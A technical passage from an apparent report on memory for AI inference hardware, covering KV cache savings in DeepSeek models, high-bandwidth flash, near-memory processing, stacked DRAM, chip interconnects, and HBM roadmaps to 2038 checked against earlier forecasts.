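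DeepSeek's releases fit this pattern. V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's at the same length, but its context window is eight times as long, so a user who fills it needs about 80% as much cache as before. The number of weights grew from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion, so even at half a byte each they take up 800 GB, compared with 671 GB for V3.2 at one byte each.

V4.1-Flash needs 2.7 GB less cache than V4-Flash for a user with a million tokens. It also has 268 billion more weights in its main network, which would take up 134 GB at half a byte each. An operator would have to serve about 50 such users on one copy of the model before the smaller caches made up for the extra weights. Another 196 billion weights, at one byte each, form lookup tables that the system can keep in ordinary DRAM.

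V4.1-Flash has about a third as many weights in its main network as V4-Pro and performs similarly on many tests, so an operator who switched from V4-Pro would need much less memory for the same work. DeepSeek's data therefore don't show whether total demand for memory will rise, because that depends on how much more people use the models once they become cheaper.

Zhao and colleagues state that the memory needs of language models grow by more than 1,000% a year. That looks too high for recent models. DeepSeek's flagship grew from 236 billion weights in V2 to 1.6 trillion about two years later, or roughly 2.6-fold a year, and lower precision offset part of the increase in memory. Growth in use is a stronger reason to expect continued demand for memory. If cache needs grew tenfold a year, like Epoch AI's measures of token demand, a tenfold saving would delay a shortage by only a year.

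The rebound weakens predictions that better models will end the memory shortage or bring prices down. It doesn't reduce how much a single AI system can hold in its working memory. A developer who uses the savings for a longer context lets the model work with more text on the same chips. V4-Pro's context window grew eightfold this way, without needing new memory.

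## Prototypes and simulations of new kinds of memory

Changes to a model can only make better use of the memory a chip already has. To raise the hardware limits, Ma and Patterson recommend four directions for research: flash memory stacked like HBM, processing close to the memory, memory stacked directly on the processor, and lower-latency links between chips. Both work at Google DeepMind, and the magazine *IEEE Computer* accepted their article in 2026. Google has since helped write a standard for stacked flash, and StorageReview's *Sandisk Tapes Out Its First HBF Memory Die* reports that Patterson has joined the advisory group of the consortium behind it. Ma and Patterson therefore have an interest in promoting flash.

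### High-bandwidth flash

Flash stores each bit as electric charge trapped behind an insulator. It holds much more than DRAM in the same space, and according to Ma and Patterson its capacity still doubles every three years, or 26% a year. The latest fourfold increase in DRAM chip capacity will take more than ten years, which means growth of less than 15% a year.

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) is a stack of flash chips that sits beside the processor, as HBM does. The flash maker Sandisk proposed it in 2025 and aims for 512 GB per stack and a read speed of 1.6 TB/s. An HBM4 stack of similar speed holds 36 to 48 GB.

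A single read from flash takes a microsecond or more, compared with tens of nanoseconds for DRAM, so flash can reach high bandwidth only by doing many reads at once. In *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) assume 16 chips with 25 independent sections each, where every section delivers a 4,096-byte page each microsecond. Together, the 400 sections deliver 1.6 TB/s. Existing fast flash is much slower. Sixteen chips of Kioxia's XL-Flash deliver 0.26 TB/s, and 16 of Samsung's Z-NAND deliver 0.09 TB/s.

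#### Why the KV cache is a poor fit

The chip writes to flash by using a high voltage to force electrons through the insulator. This is slow and gradually damages the cell. Son and colleagues assume that writing a page takes 100 microseconds, a hundred times as long as reading one.

Weights suit flash because they don't change during inference. An operator who installed a new model every month would write each cell only 36 times in three years.

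The KV cache changes constantly. At one byte per value, Llama 3 405B's cache for a 103,500-token prompt takes up 27 GB. Writing it would take about 2 milliseconds with eight HBM4 stacks and 0.2 seconds with eight HBF stacks. Decode then adds 2,048 bytes per token in each layer, which is half a flash page, so the system has to collect new entries in another memory before writing them to HBF.

Wear is a bigger problem than speed. A flash cell that stores one bit survives about 100,000 writes. The more common three-bit kind survives only 1,000 to 3,000, according to TrendForce's *Korean Researcher Says HBM9 Could Arrive in 2040* (2025). Eight HBF stacks hold 4,096 GB and can write 128 GB a second, so at full speed they would overwrite every cell in 32 seconds. When Son and colleagues simulated Llama 4 Maverick, the system spent 5 to 13.9% of its time writing caches for new requests. Over three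 years, that comes to between 150,000 and 410,000 writes per cell. Their own count also exceeds 100,000 writes per cell in most of the cases they tried.

Operators could reduce the wear by having the chip write the cache more gently than data that must survive for years, since a cache only has to last for minutes or hours. Son and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, but they tested models with large caches. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token, 1/290 as much as Llama 3 405B at one byte per value, so it would wear out flash far more slowly for the same number of tokens.

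Ma and Patterson would keep slowly changing text in flash, including large codebases, collections of research papers and the documents behind a search engine. An operator could process such a text once and store its KV cache for all users. One HBF stack could hold the cache for about 2 million tokens with Llama 3 405B or 575 million with V4.1-Flash.

Reading a full stack of context takes 0.32 seconds, so a Llama user would get about three tokens a second. V4.1-Flash reads only selected entries, but each takes up 288 bytes and flash delivers whole pages. If the entries are scattered, only 7% of what the chip reads is useful. *FlashAccel* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) proposes a GPU with both HBM and HBF that arranges weights and caches on the flash to waste less of its bandwidth.

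#### What the simulations show

Son and colleagues went further than Ma and Patterson by putting the weights and all the caches in flash. They simulated the decode phase for Llama 3 405B and Llama 4 Maverick on 1 to 16 GPUs. The table shows three of the memory systems they compared and how long it would take to read the full contents of each.

| Memory on one GPU | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Write bandwidth | Time to read all of it |
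|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight HBM4 stacks | 288 GB | 12.8 TB/s | 12.8 TB/s | 23 milliseconds |
| Eight HBF stacks at the target speed | 4,096 GB | 12.8 TB/s | 0.13 TB/s | 320 milliseconds |
| Eight stacks at the speed of today's fast flash | 4,096 GB | 2.8 TB/s | 0.08 TB/s | 1.5 seconds |

Both flash systems keep intermediate results in SRAM, because writing those to flash would increase the wear by up to a hundred times.

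With eight GPUs and at most 0.1 seconds per token, HBF at the target speed served 1.7 to 5.3 times as many users per GPU as HBM4. A single GPU with HBF could run either model, while HBM4 systems needed at least four GPUs. Systems with the slower flash often served fewer users than those with HBM4 and left up to 95% of the flash capacity empty, because reading more data would have taken too long.

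A limit of 0.1 seconds per token means ten tokens a second, which is slow for a commercial service. At the 35 tokens a second that Epoch AI assumed for ordinary users, each pass lasts 29 milliseconds, and a GPU can read 366 GB in that time. That is only a little more than HBM4 already holds, so most of the extra capacity could hold only data that the current pass doesn't need.

The pattern was the same in simulations of Llama 4 Maverick with long contexts on 16 GPUs. HBF increased output per GPU by 4.1% with a limit of 0.05 seconds per token, and by 14.8% when requests only had to finish within 24 hours. HBF therefore looks more useful for cheap overnight work, or for fitting a large model on fewer GPUs, than for fast service.

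Sandisk's claims are stronger. StorageReview describes a chart from the company's August 2026 investor day that shows four GPUs with HBF producing as many tokens as eight with HBM. The chart comes from internal tests and shows no values for tokens per second. In the closest case that Son and colleagues report, Llama 4 Maverick with long contexts, four GPUs with HBF each produced 15% more tokens than each GPU in a group of eight with HBM4, so the four together would produce 58% as many as the eight.

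Estimates of HBF's power use also differ. Sandisk describes it as close to HBM4's, while Ma and Patterson put it at up to 80 watts per stack, compared with 40 for HBM4. In a GPU package with eight stacks, HBF could then use 320 watts more than HBM4. An operator might still save energy overall if HBF reduced the number of GPUs needed.

#### Samples and plans

Sandisk and SK Hynix published the first high-bandwidth flash (HBF) specification on 3 August, with contributions from Google and the chip designer Tenstorrent (Sandisk, 2026). The specification allows stacks of 8 or 16 chips and defines three speed grades, ranging from about 0.4 to 3.0 TB/s. The Korea Times' *SK hynix, Sandisk unveil standards for high-bandwidth flash memory* (2026) reports that HBF will connect to processors through an open standard for links between chips in a package, so it can work with CPUs and GPUs from different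 makers.

The lowest speed grade is close to the 0.35 TB/s per stack that Son and colleagues assumed for their slower system, so a product could meet the standard and still be too slow to replace HBM.

In August 2025, Sandisk planned to deliver samples of its HBF memory in the second half of 2026 and expected samples of inference devices that use it in early 2027. A year later, it had finished designing its first HBF chip and sent the design for manufacture. It now promises product samples in 2027. According to StorageReview, before then the chips have to reach their target speed, enough of them have to work, and they have to survive stacking and heat.

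TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product* (2026) cites analysts who expect mass production in 2028. TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash* puts large-scale demand from data centres closer to 2030. SK Hynix has given no date for HBF, although it gave one for its next generation of ordinary flash drives in the same announcement.

Sandisk also lacks its own factory to make the wafers. It shares production with Kioxia, which has not joined the HBF consortium, according to ServerNews' *SanDisk сделала ставку на HBF, но выпускать её пока негде*. Kioxia's own approach connects flash chips in a chain instead of a stack. Its 2025 prototype holds 5 TB but reads only 64 GB a second. Sandisk is preparing a pilot production line, probably in Japan. NVIDIA has not announced plans to use HBF, so the first devices may come from other companies.

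Researchers at KAIST are studying systems that combine HBF with HBM or cheaper graphics memory. They are also studying the heat and power problems of such packages. This work consists of design studies and analyses of how language models would use the memory.

Even if HBF works, it may not be cheap at first. Sandisk promises 8 to 16 times HBM's capacity at a similar cost, but TrendForce reports that Sandisk expects gross margins of around 80% and has already committed about half of its fiscal 2027 output. HBF would ease the DRAM shortage by shifting demand to flash, which is also in short supply.

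### Processing near memory

A DRAM chip can read from its many banks of cells at the same time, but the connection to the processor is too narrow to carry most of that data at once. Processing the data closer to the cells avoids this bottleneck because only the results have to travel to the main processor, and these are much smaller than the weights or the cache.

Researchers use the terms for this idea loosely, so Ma and Patterson distinguish in-memory processing, which puts small processors on the memory chip itself, from near-memory processing, which puts them on a separate chip nearby.

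For the same power, in-memory processing offers 5 to 10 times the bandwidth of standard memory, while near-memory processing offers 2 to 5 times. But factories optimize DRAM chips for dense, low-leakage cells, so processors on them are slow and use a lot of power. The processors also take up space that could hold memory.

Software is the larger obstacle. Each small processor can work only on its own bank, which holds 32 to 64 MB. At one byte per weight, Llama 3 405B would have to be split into at least 6,300 pieces, and the programmer would have to limit how much data moves between them. A near-memory chip can work on 16 to 32 GB, so about 13 pieces would be enough. Ma and Patterson consider in-memory processing more promising for phones, which run smaller models for a single user.

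Samsung, SK Hynix and the start-up UPMEM have all built in-memory processors, but evidence on how such hardware would run a large language model comes mainly from calculation. In an appendix to the LIMINAL study, Davies and colleagues modelled a published design called CENT and compared it with ordinary chips that use HBM3. The table gives the highest speed, in tokens per second, for one user of Llama 3 405B.

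| System | 4K tokens of context | 128K tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| CENT | 55 | 11 |
| Eight chips with HBM3 | 86 | 80 |
| 128 chips with HBM3 | 776 | 743 |

Davies and colleagues conclude that the approach can't compete for large-scale serving, but they limit this finding to CENT, which runs all of a user's attention on one device. That device has to read the whole KV cache alone, which is why speed falls so sharply as the context grows. A design that spread the cache over many devices could do better but would have to synchronize them. DeepSeek-V3 did not fit on CENT.

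Qualcomm is developing a commercial near-memory design called High Bandwidth Compute. The main processor handles complex work, while a second chip inside the memory package performs operations that need a lot of data. According to Qualcomm's *The next frontier in AI inference infrastructure* (July 2026), the company designed its AI250 accelerator to have 18 times the effective memory bandwidth of its AI200, and the later AI300 to have 54 times as much as the AI200.

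These are design goals, not measurements, and Qualcomm compares them with the AI200, which uses LPDDR5X, a slow memory by the standards of AI chips. Qualcomm doesn't state the AI200's bandwidth. If it were 1.2 TB/s, like the LPDDR5X on NVIDIA's Vera CPU, the AI250 would reach about 22 TB/s, slightly more than the Rubin GPU. If it were 0.6 TB/s, the AI250 would be well below Rubin. "Effective" bandwidth also counts data that never leave the memory package, so operations that run on the main processor would not benefit from it. Qualcomm gives no shipping date for either product in this description.

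### Memory stacked on the processor

HBM sits beside the processor, so its signals have to cross the edge of the processor chip. A square chip of 800 square millimetres has a perimeter of only 113 millimetres, and links to other chips take up some of that. Memory on top of the processor can connect over the chip's whole area.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today* gives figures from the chip designer Broadcom for the density of connections between stacked chips. Bonding the chips directly, with their wiring layers facing each other, allows 14,000 connections per square millimetre, compared with about 1,500 if signals have to pass through the silicon of the lower chip. The eight HBM4 stacks of a Rubin GPU have 16,384 data pins in total, so direct bonding would fit nearly as many connections in one square millimetre.

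With so many connections available, each can be slow. At one gigabit a second per connection, the 30 TB/s that Davies and colleagues assume for stacked DRAM would take 240,000 connections, which occupy 17 square millimetres. Connections this slow need simpler circuits than Rubin's pins, which run at 9.4 gigabits a second. Vertical connections are also much shorter than the wires to an HBM stack, so charging them takes less energy per bit.

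Designers can stack memory and logic in two ways. One is to add processors to the base chip of an HBM stack, which is also a form of near-memory processing. Ma and Patterson estimate that this cuts power by a factor of 2 to 3 but leaves bandwidth unchanged, because the connections to the DRAM above stay the same. The other is to build a custom stack with denser connections, which also increases bandwidth.

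#### Heat and capacity

A stack produces more heat per square millimetre of surface than chips placed side by side. At the 1 watt per square millimetre that Davies and colleagues assume, a full-sized processor gives off 800 watts. If the memory is on top, this heat has to pass through it to reach the cooler. DRAM cells leak charge faster when they are hot, so the chip must refresh them more often, which leaves less time and energy for useful reads.

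Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor at a lower clock speed and voltage. That would slow the decode phase only slightly, because the arithmetic units are mostly idle then. The same chip would be slow at prefill, but many operators already run prefill on separate machines.

Stacked DRAM has a small capacity because it can't cover more area than the processor below it. Davies and colleagues give a capacity of 36 GB for a chip with stacked DRAM, compared with 192 GB for their HBM4 chip. At one byte per weight, it would take 12 of the stacked-DRAM chips to hold Llama 3 405B and 28 to hold a model with a trillion weights.

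On the other hand, a chip with 36 GB and 30 TB/s can read all its memory in 1.2 milliseconds. Its bandwidth would allow each user over 800 tokens a second even when the memory is full, compared with 67 on Rubin. Stacked DRAM therefore suits fast service better than long contexts, although an operator could add capacity with more chips if the chips could synchronize quickly.

#### What manufacturers have stacked so far

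TSMC has bonded chips for commercial products since at least 2022, when AMD began selling processors with an extra layer of SRAM stacked on them. TSMC offered a spacing of 9 micrometres between connections in 2023, reached 6 in 2025 and plans 4.5 by 2029. A spacing of 4.5 micrometres would fit four times as many connections in the same area as 9.

Customers have moved more cautiously. Fujitsu's Monaka, a data-centre CPU planned for volume production in 2027, still uses the 9-micrometre spacing. Monaka and AMD's processors both combine logic with SRAM, which holds too little for a large model, so neither demonstrates the kind of memory that Davies and colleagues modelled.

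Kevin Zhang, a TSMC executive, expects stacking DRAM directly on compute chips to become more important as models grow, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. He gave no date for a product. Qualcomm says manufacturers are starting to bond DRAM to logic in high volume, but doesn't name a product made this way.

### Low-latency links

Larger or faster memory can reduce communication by letting a model run on fewer chips. For models that still need many chips, Ma and Patterson argue that designers should accept lower bandwidth on the links between chips in exchange for lower latency, because the messages sent during decode are short.

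For one user of Llama 3 405B, a partial sum has 16,384 numbers, or 33 kilobytes at two bytes each. Sending it takes about 11 nanoseconds at Rubin's link speed of 3 TB/s. Davies and colleagues assume that a synchronization across 128 chips takes 1,500 nanoseconds, so doubling the bandwidth would save less than 1% of that time.

#### Fewer steps

One remedy is a network in which messages pass through fewer chips or switches. If 1,024 chips form a ring, a message to the farthest chip takes 512 steps. In a three-dimensional grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, with opposite sides joined, it takes 16. On Google's TPU 8i, it takes at most 7. At 100 nanoseconds per step, going from 16 steps to 7 saves 0.9 microseconds. But each chip has to divide its bandwidth among more neighbours.

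Switches can also do some of the addition. When 128 chips in a ring add up their partial sums and distribute the total, they need 254 steps. If they combine their sums in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and return the total the same way, they need 14. With a switch that can add, they need only two, because each chip sends its numbers to the switch and gets the total back. NVIDIA's NVLink and InfiniBand switches can already do this, as can some Ethernet switches.

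Changes to the processor can save further time. A chip could store short messages directly in SRAM instead of sending them through DRAM first, and its arithmetic units could sit closer to the network connection. Ma and Patterson also suggest that a chip could use an earlier result or made-up data instead of waiting for a late message. That would prevent one slow chip from delaying the others, but someone would have to show that the model's answers remain good enough.

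#### Optics in the package

At high data rates, electrical signals fade within a few metres of copper cable. Light can travel much farther through glass fibre, and one fibre can carry several colours of light, each carrying separate data. Data centres have used optical links between racks for years, usually with a plug-in module at the edge of the equipment that converts between electricity and light. The newer approach does this inside the chip's package, so the electrical signal travels only a few millimetres.

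TSMC's version is called COUPE. According to TrendForce, TSMC says a COUPE device that encodes 200 gigabits a second onto light went into production in 2026. TSMC claims four times the energy efficiency of copper links and one tenth of their latency.

The tenfold reduction can't apply to a whole synchronization. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to cross a metre of fibre, which is no faster than an electrical signal in a good copper cable. Optics in the package can instead shorten the processing that electrical links need to clean up a weak signal. The switch still has to convert the light back into electrical signals, read each message's destination, wait for a free output and add up the partial sums.

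Suppose the links account for 200 of the 1,000 nanoseconds a synchronization takes. Cutting the link time by 90% would still leave a total of 820 nanoseconds. With NVIDIA's standard communication software, a synchronization takes about 10 microseconds, so the user would hardly notice a saving of 180 nanoseconds.

The longer reach of optics may help more. Copper restricts the fastest links to chips in the same rack or a few neighbouring ones. With optics, an operator could connect chips in many racks to the same layer of switches and avoid some intermediate steps. A model that needs hundreds of small-memory chips would benefit most.

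### How close each is to volume production

Low-latency links are the furthest along, because companies already sell switches that add up partial sums. Near-memory processing comes second, with working hardware from several companies, although the product aimed most directly at large language models has no announced shipping date. HBF comes third. Its dates are better defined, but so far only the chip design is finished. Stacked DRAM comes last, because manufacturers have proved the bonding method mainly with SRAM.

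| Direction | Furthest stage reached | Next announced step |
|---|---|---|
| Low-latency links | adding switches on sale, optical parts in production | – |
| Processing near memory | working chips from several makers | Qualcomm's AI250, no date given |
| High-bandwidth flash | first chip taped out in 2026 | samples in 2027, mass production in 2028 |
| DRAM stacked on the processor | only SRAM versions in volume production, since 2022 | no date given |

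The middle two would swap places if the ranking were based on having a firm date for language-model hardware. Near-memory processing and stacked DRAM may also arrive together, because a processor bonded to DRAM is both. HBF is the only one of the four that would greatly increase each GPU's memory, but on its current schedule operators could not install it in large numbers before 2028.

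## Roadmaps to 2038 and how earlier ones fared

Chip designers have to choose how much memory to put in an accelerator years before that memory goes on sale. Memory makers, packaging companies and data-centre builders have to plan just as far ahead. They all coordinate through roadmaps, which are dated lists of what a technology should be able to do. Some roadmaps describe products a company intends to sell, and others describe what a factory should be able to make for its customers. Researchers also publish roadmaps of what they think is technically possible.

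### Who writes roadmaps

NVIDIA and AMD publish product plans so that customers can prepare buildings and power supplies, and to keep investors and buyers from turning to a competitor. Both companies therefore have a reason to announce high figures early. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* describes the plan NVIDIA presented in March 2026. Rubin would arrive in 2026, and Rubin Ultra in 2027 with four processor dies and 1 TB of HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4. Feynman would follow in 2028 with stacked dies and custom HBM. AMD has announced its MI500 series for 2027, also with HBM4E.

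TSMC's plan covers packaging. Its CoWoS method places processors and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of wiring called an interposer. TSMC measures package size in reticles. A reticle is the largest area a machine can print in a single exposure, 26 by 33 millimetres. TSMC wants customers to design for its packages instead of Intel's. Its dates refer to when its factories will be ready, and a customer may use the full size later or never.

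KAIST's projection runs furthest, to 2038. A laboratory at the university published the 371-page document in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *HBM development roadmap revealed* stresses that it describes a hypothetical future and is not a commitment by any company. The laboratory works on memory packages and cooling, so the document also promotes the laboratory's own research.

Industry bodies also write roadmaps. Volunteer experts wrote IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2022), or IRDS, and state that they disregard commercial considerations about individual products. SRC, a research consortium, published its MAPT Roadmap 2.0 with contributions from more than 370 people at 132 organisations and funding from the US Department of Commerce. The roadmap sets out strategies for chipmaking, packaging and training workers. SRC manages research for its members, so it benefits when a roadmap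 persuades governments and companies to fund more research.

### What the plans promise

The table combines the plans that give dates. KAIST's figures come from Blocks and Files' *Four more HBM generations to arrive* and from Tom's Hardware. The last column is also the shortest possible time per token when the memory is full.

| Year | Plan | Stacks per package | Capacity per stack | Bandwidth per stack | Time to read a full stack |
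|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | NVIDIA Rubin, as sold | 8 | 36 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 15 ms |
| 2027 | NVIDIA Rubin Ultra, as announced | 16 | 64 GB | – | – |
| 2027 | TSMC, 9.5 reticles | 12 or more | – | – | – |
| 2028 | TSMC, 14 reticles | 20 | – | – | – |
| 2029 | TSMC, over 14 reticles | up to 24 | – | 7.6–9.3 TB/s, implied | – |
| 2029 | KAIST, HBM5 | – | 80 GB | 4 TB/s | 20 ms |
| 2032 | KAIST, HBM6 | – | 96–120 GB | 8 TB/s | 12–15 ms |
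| 2035 | KAIST, HBM7 | – | 160–192 GB | 24 TB/s | 7–8 ms |
| 2038 | KAIST, HBM8 | – | 200–240 GB | 64 TB/s | 3–4 ms |

Tom's Hardware also lists 5,120 to 6,144 GB per stack for HBM8. That range must be the total for a package, because the same article puts a single stack at 240 GB.

Over the whole period, KAIST's projection roughly extends recent trends. Bandwidth per stack grew by 35% a year from the A100 to Rubin, and KAIST projects growth of about 33% a year from HBM4 to HBM8. Capacity per stack grew by about 14% a year, and KAIST expects 14–17%.

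KAIST expects bandwidth per stack to grow unevenly, quadrupling between 2026 and 2032 and then growing eightfold by 2038. On these figures, reading all of HBM6's memory in 2032 would take about as long as reading all of Rubin's does now. A user whose work filled the memory would get a longer context but no more tokens per second until HBM7.

### How much bandwidth in 2029

TSMC expects far more bandwidth than KAIST does. It says a package with 24 stacks of HBM5E in 2029 will have up to 34 times the bandwidth of a 2024 package with eight stacks of HBM3, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*.

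The speed implied by that multiple depends on how fast the 2024 stacks were. The HBM3 standard allows 0.82 TB/s per stack, or 6.6 TB/s for eight. The five active stacks on an H100 run at 0.67 TB/s each, and eight of those would give 5.4 TB/s. Multiplying these totals by 34 gives 182 to 223 TB/s for the 2029 package, or 7.6 to 9.3 TB/s for each of its 24 stacks. KAIST expects 4 TB/s per stack in 2029 and 8 TB/s only in 2032.

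#### What TSMC counts

TSMC attributes the gain to "higher data rates, more I/O, and more stacks". Going from eight stacks to 24 accounts for a factor of three, so each stack must be about 11 times as fast. HBM3 has 1,024 data pins. If HBM5E has 4,096, as KAIST and the chip company Marvell have proposed for HBM5, each pin must carry 15 to 18 gigabits a second. With HBM4's 2,048 pins, each would have to carry 30 to 36, well beyond what memory makers have announced.

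The figure of 34 is therefore the peak for the largest package TSMC expects to make, filled with the fastest memory it expects to be available. The choice of baseline also makes the increase look larger, because NVIDIA's B200, introduced in 2024, already had 8 TB/s. The 2029 package would have 23 to 28 times as much.

TSMC calculates its claimed 48-fold increase in processor transistors in a similar way. The number of processor chips rises from two to 24, and each chip has four times the transistor density. The baseline is a package made with TSMC's 7-nanometre process, although leading AI chips had moved to newer processes by 2024.

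#### Which figure has better support

KAIST's HBM5 figure assumes 4,096 pins at 8 gigabits a second each. Rubin's pins already run at 9.4. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* gives an expected official rate of around 12 for HBM4E, and suppliers already offer controllers rated for 16. In Asia Today's *삼성 “HBM5 베이스다이에 2나노 적용”…파운드리 경쟁력으로 승부*, a Samsung executive says the company's HBM4E exceeds 14. For KAIST to be right about 2029, memory makers would have to slow their pins down when they add more of them. This is possible because slower pins use less energy, but Samsung plans to make its pins faster.

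Samsung wants HBM5 to be twice as fast as HBM4E. With 2,048 pins at 12 to 14 gigabits a second each, HBM4E delivers 3.1 to 3.6 TB/s per stack, so HBM5 would deliver 6.1 to 7.2 TB/s. Tom's Hardware gives a figure of only about 4 TB/s for HBM5 because it assumes HBM4E delivers 2 TB/s, which is inconsistent with the 12 gigabits a second in the same article. The Samsung executive expects HBM5 to need at least about a 50% higher operating speed than HBM4E. If he means the speed of each pin, doubling the bandwidth with a 50% increase would also take a third more pins.

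NVIDIA's memory plans also suggest that KAIST's figure is too low. HardverFokusz.hu's *Saját NVHBM memóriát fejleszt az NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the custom memory for Feynman, called NVHBM, should have 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E and use 15% less power. Its bandwidth would then be 4.0 to 4.7 TB/s per stack, so a product planned for 2028 would reach KAIST's HBM5 level with memory one generation older.

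The evidence therefore supports 6 to 7 TB/s for HBM5 better than 4 TB/s. TSMC's 7.6 to 9.3 TB/s is plausible for an improved version such as HBM5E, but 2029 looks early for that, because Tom's Hardware expects HBM5 itself in 2028 or 2029 and NVIDIA planned to use HBM4E a year after HBM4. TSMC's dates for memory also seem imprecise. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's latest plan pairs the 2027 package with HBM5, whereas TrendForce's *TSMC on Track to Qualify Ultra-Large CoWoS with 9x Reticle Sizes* (2024) listed HBM4 for a package of nearly the same size.

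A 24-stack package with HBM5 at Samsung's target speed would have 147 to 172 TB/s of bandwidth. That is still eight to nine times Rubin's, but it depends on Samsung reaching its target, and JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, has not yet published a specification for it.

### Physical obstacles

#### Height and bonding

The processor and the memory stacks beside it share one flat cooler, so they have to be about the same height. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* gives the height limit as 775 micrometres, the thickness of a standard silicon wafer.

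Each additional layer in a stack makes the others thinner. In a stack of 12 DRAM chips on a base chip, each chip and the gap beneath it have an average of 60 micrometres. That average falls to 46 micrometres with 16 DRAM chips, 37 with 20 and 31 with 24, and chips this thin bend and crack easily. KAIST expects 16 layers in HBM5 and up to 24 in HBM7. Samsung intends to offer HBM5 with 12, 16 or 20 layers, according to DonanımHaber's *Samsung’un bellek haritası netleşti*.

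Manufacturers currently connect the layers with tiny balls of solder, called microbumps, which leave gaps between the layers. If each gap were 10 micrometres, 24 of them would take up almost a third of the total height. In hybrid bonding, manufacturers polish the surfaces and join copper directly to copper, which almost eliminates the gap and lets heat escape more easily. But the surfaces have to be extremely flat and clean, because a speck of dust can hold two chips apart.

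Every extra layer also adds a chance of failure, and a failed stack wastes all the chips in it. If 99% of bonds succeeded and the maker couldn't repair the rest, 85% of 16-layer stacks would work, but only 79% of 24-layer stacks.

The industry considered hybrid bonding for HBM4. SK Hynix has kept solder through Rubin and now proposes switching to hybrid bonding for HBM5. KAIST projects that HBM5 will still use microbumps and that copper bonding will arrive with HBM6 in 2032.

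#### Heat

KAIST expects power per stack to rise from 75 watts for HBM4 to 180 for HBM8, though Ma and Patterson put HBM4 at only 40 watts. For HBM5, Tom's Hardware reports 100 watts and 3D InCites reports 120. At those values, the memory alone in a 24-stack package would use 2.4 to 2.9 kilowatts.

Even so, these power figures assume large gains in efficiency. Between HBM4 and HBM8, bandwidth per stack grows by a factor of 32 and power by a factor of 2.4, so the energy to move one bit has to fall by a factor of 13. At HBM4's energy per bit, an HBM8 stack would use 2,400 watts. Samsung's target for HBM5 is 20% better performance per watt, and five such improvements in a row would cut the energy per bit by a factor of only 2.5.

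The cooling has to change as well. Blocks and Files reports that KAIST expects immersion in liquid for HBM5 and cooling channels in or next to the chips for HBM7 and HBM8. Samsung is adding a block to HBM5 that should reduce the stack's resistance to heat flow by 20%. The stack could then give off 25% more heat at the same temperature, but KAIST expects its power consumption to rise by at least 33%.

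#### Package size

A package of 14 reticles has an area of about 12,000 square millimetres, slightly more than a compact disc. It sits on a larger board called a substrate. TSMC expects its 9.5-reticle package to need a 120 by 150 millimetre substrate.

Silicon and the materials around it expand at different rates when heated, so a large package warps during manufacture. Hardwareluxx's *Probleme beim Packaging* explains that warping of a few micrometres can prevent some chips from making full contact with the wiring beneath them. The industry is developing glass substrates, partly to reduce warping. Substrates are also scarce. In TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026), TSMC's head of packaging names memory and the standard substrate material as the main bottlenecks for the next few years.

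TSMC's plan also requires packages to grow faster than before. CoWoS packages grew from 1.5 reticles in 2016 to 5.5 in 2026, or 14% a year. Reaching 14 reticles by 2028 would require growth of 60% a year. Intel similarly plans packages of more than 8 reticles in 2026 and more than 12 by 2028, so it also considers such sizes feasible.

Tom's Hardware expects the largest packages to cost about ten times as much as those of the mid-2020s. If bandwidth rises 34-fold and cost rises tenfold, bandwidth per dollar rises 3.4-fold over five years, or 28% a year.

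#### The edge of the chip

An HBM stack needs about 11 millimetres of the processor's edge for its connections, so two or three stacks fit along the longer side of a full-sized die. In a large package, many dies also need part of their edge for links to neighbouring dies.

Adding stacks to a package doesn't necessarily give each processor more bandwidth. Rubin has four stacks for each of its two dies. TrendForce describes TSMC's 14-reticle package as having around ten large dies and 20 stacks, or two per die. With HBM5 at 6.1 to 7.2 TB/s per stack, each die would have 12 to 14 TB/s, compared with 9.6 TB/s on Rubin. Most of the package's bandwidth gain therefore comes from combining the equivalent of five GPUs. For a single user, the main benefit of such a package would be shorter connections between the dies, which could reduce synchronization delay.

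Memory makers can also put more connections into the same length of edge. HBM4 has about 190 data pins per millimetre. KAIST's HBM8, with 16,384 pins, would need almost 1,500 per millimetre if its stacks were equally wide, and KAIST suggests mounting memory on both sides of the interposer. Samsung hopes to avoid using the edge at all by placing its zHBM memory on top of the processor. Wang (2026), in *Samsung bets on zHBM as 2.5D memory nears its limits*, reports a goal of raising the speed for each user from about 100 to 1,000 tokens a second. DonanımHaber expects zHBM after 2029.

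### How earlier research forecasts did

The 2022 IRDS includes forecasts for GPUs with HBM. The table compares these forecasts with NVIDIA's leading product in each year. Where the table shows two values, different parts of the IRDS give different forecasts.

| Year | Forecast bandwidth | Actual bandwidth | Forecast capacity | Actual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s (H100) | 80 GB | 80 GB |
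| 2024 | 4 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s (B200) | 256 GB | 180 GB |
| 2026 | 4–5 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s (Rubin) | 512 GB | 288 GB |
| 2034 | 8–10 TB/s | – | 1,024 GB | – |

The IRDS bandwidth forecast was much too low. Rubin's bandwidth is four to five times the forecast for 2026 and about twice the forecast for 2034. The B200 reached 8 TB/s in 2024, six years before the IRDS expected it. The capacity forecast was too high. Rubin has 56% of the forecast capacity, and AMD's MI455X, with 432 GB, has 84%.

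Together, these errors make a large difference to users. A GPU with 512 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth would take 128 milliseconds to read all its memory. When the memory is full, that would limit each user to eight tokens a second, compared with 67 on Rubin.

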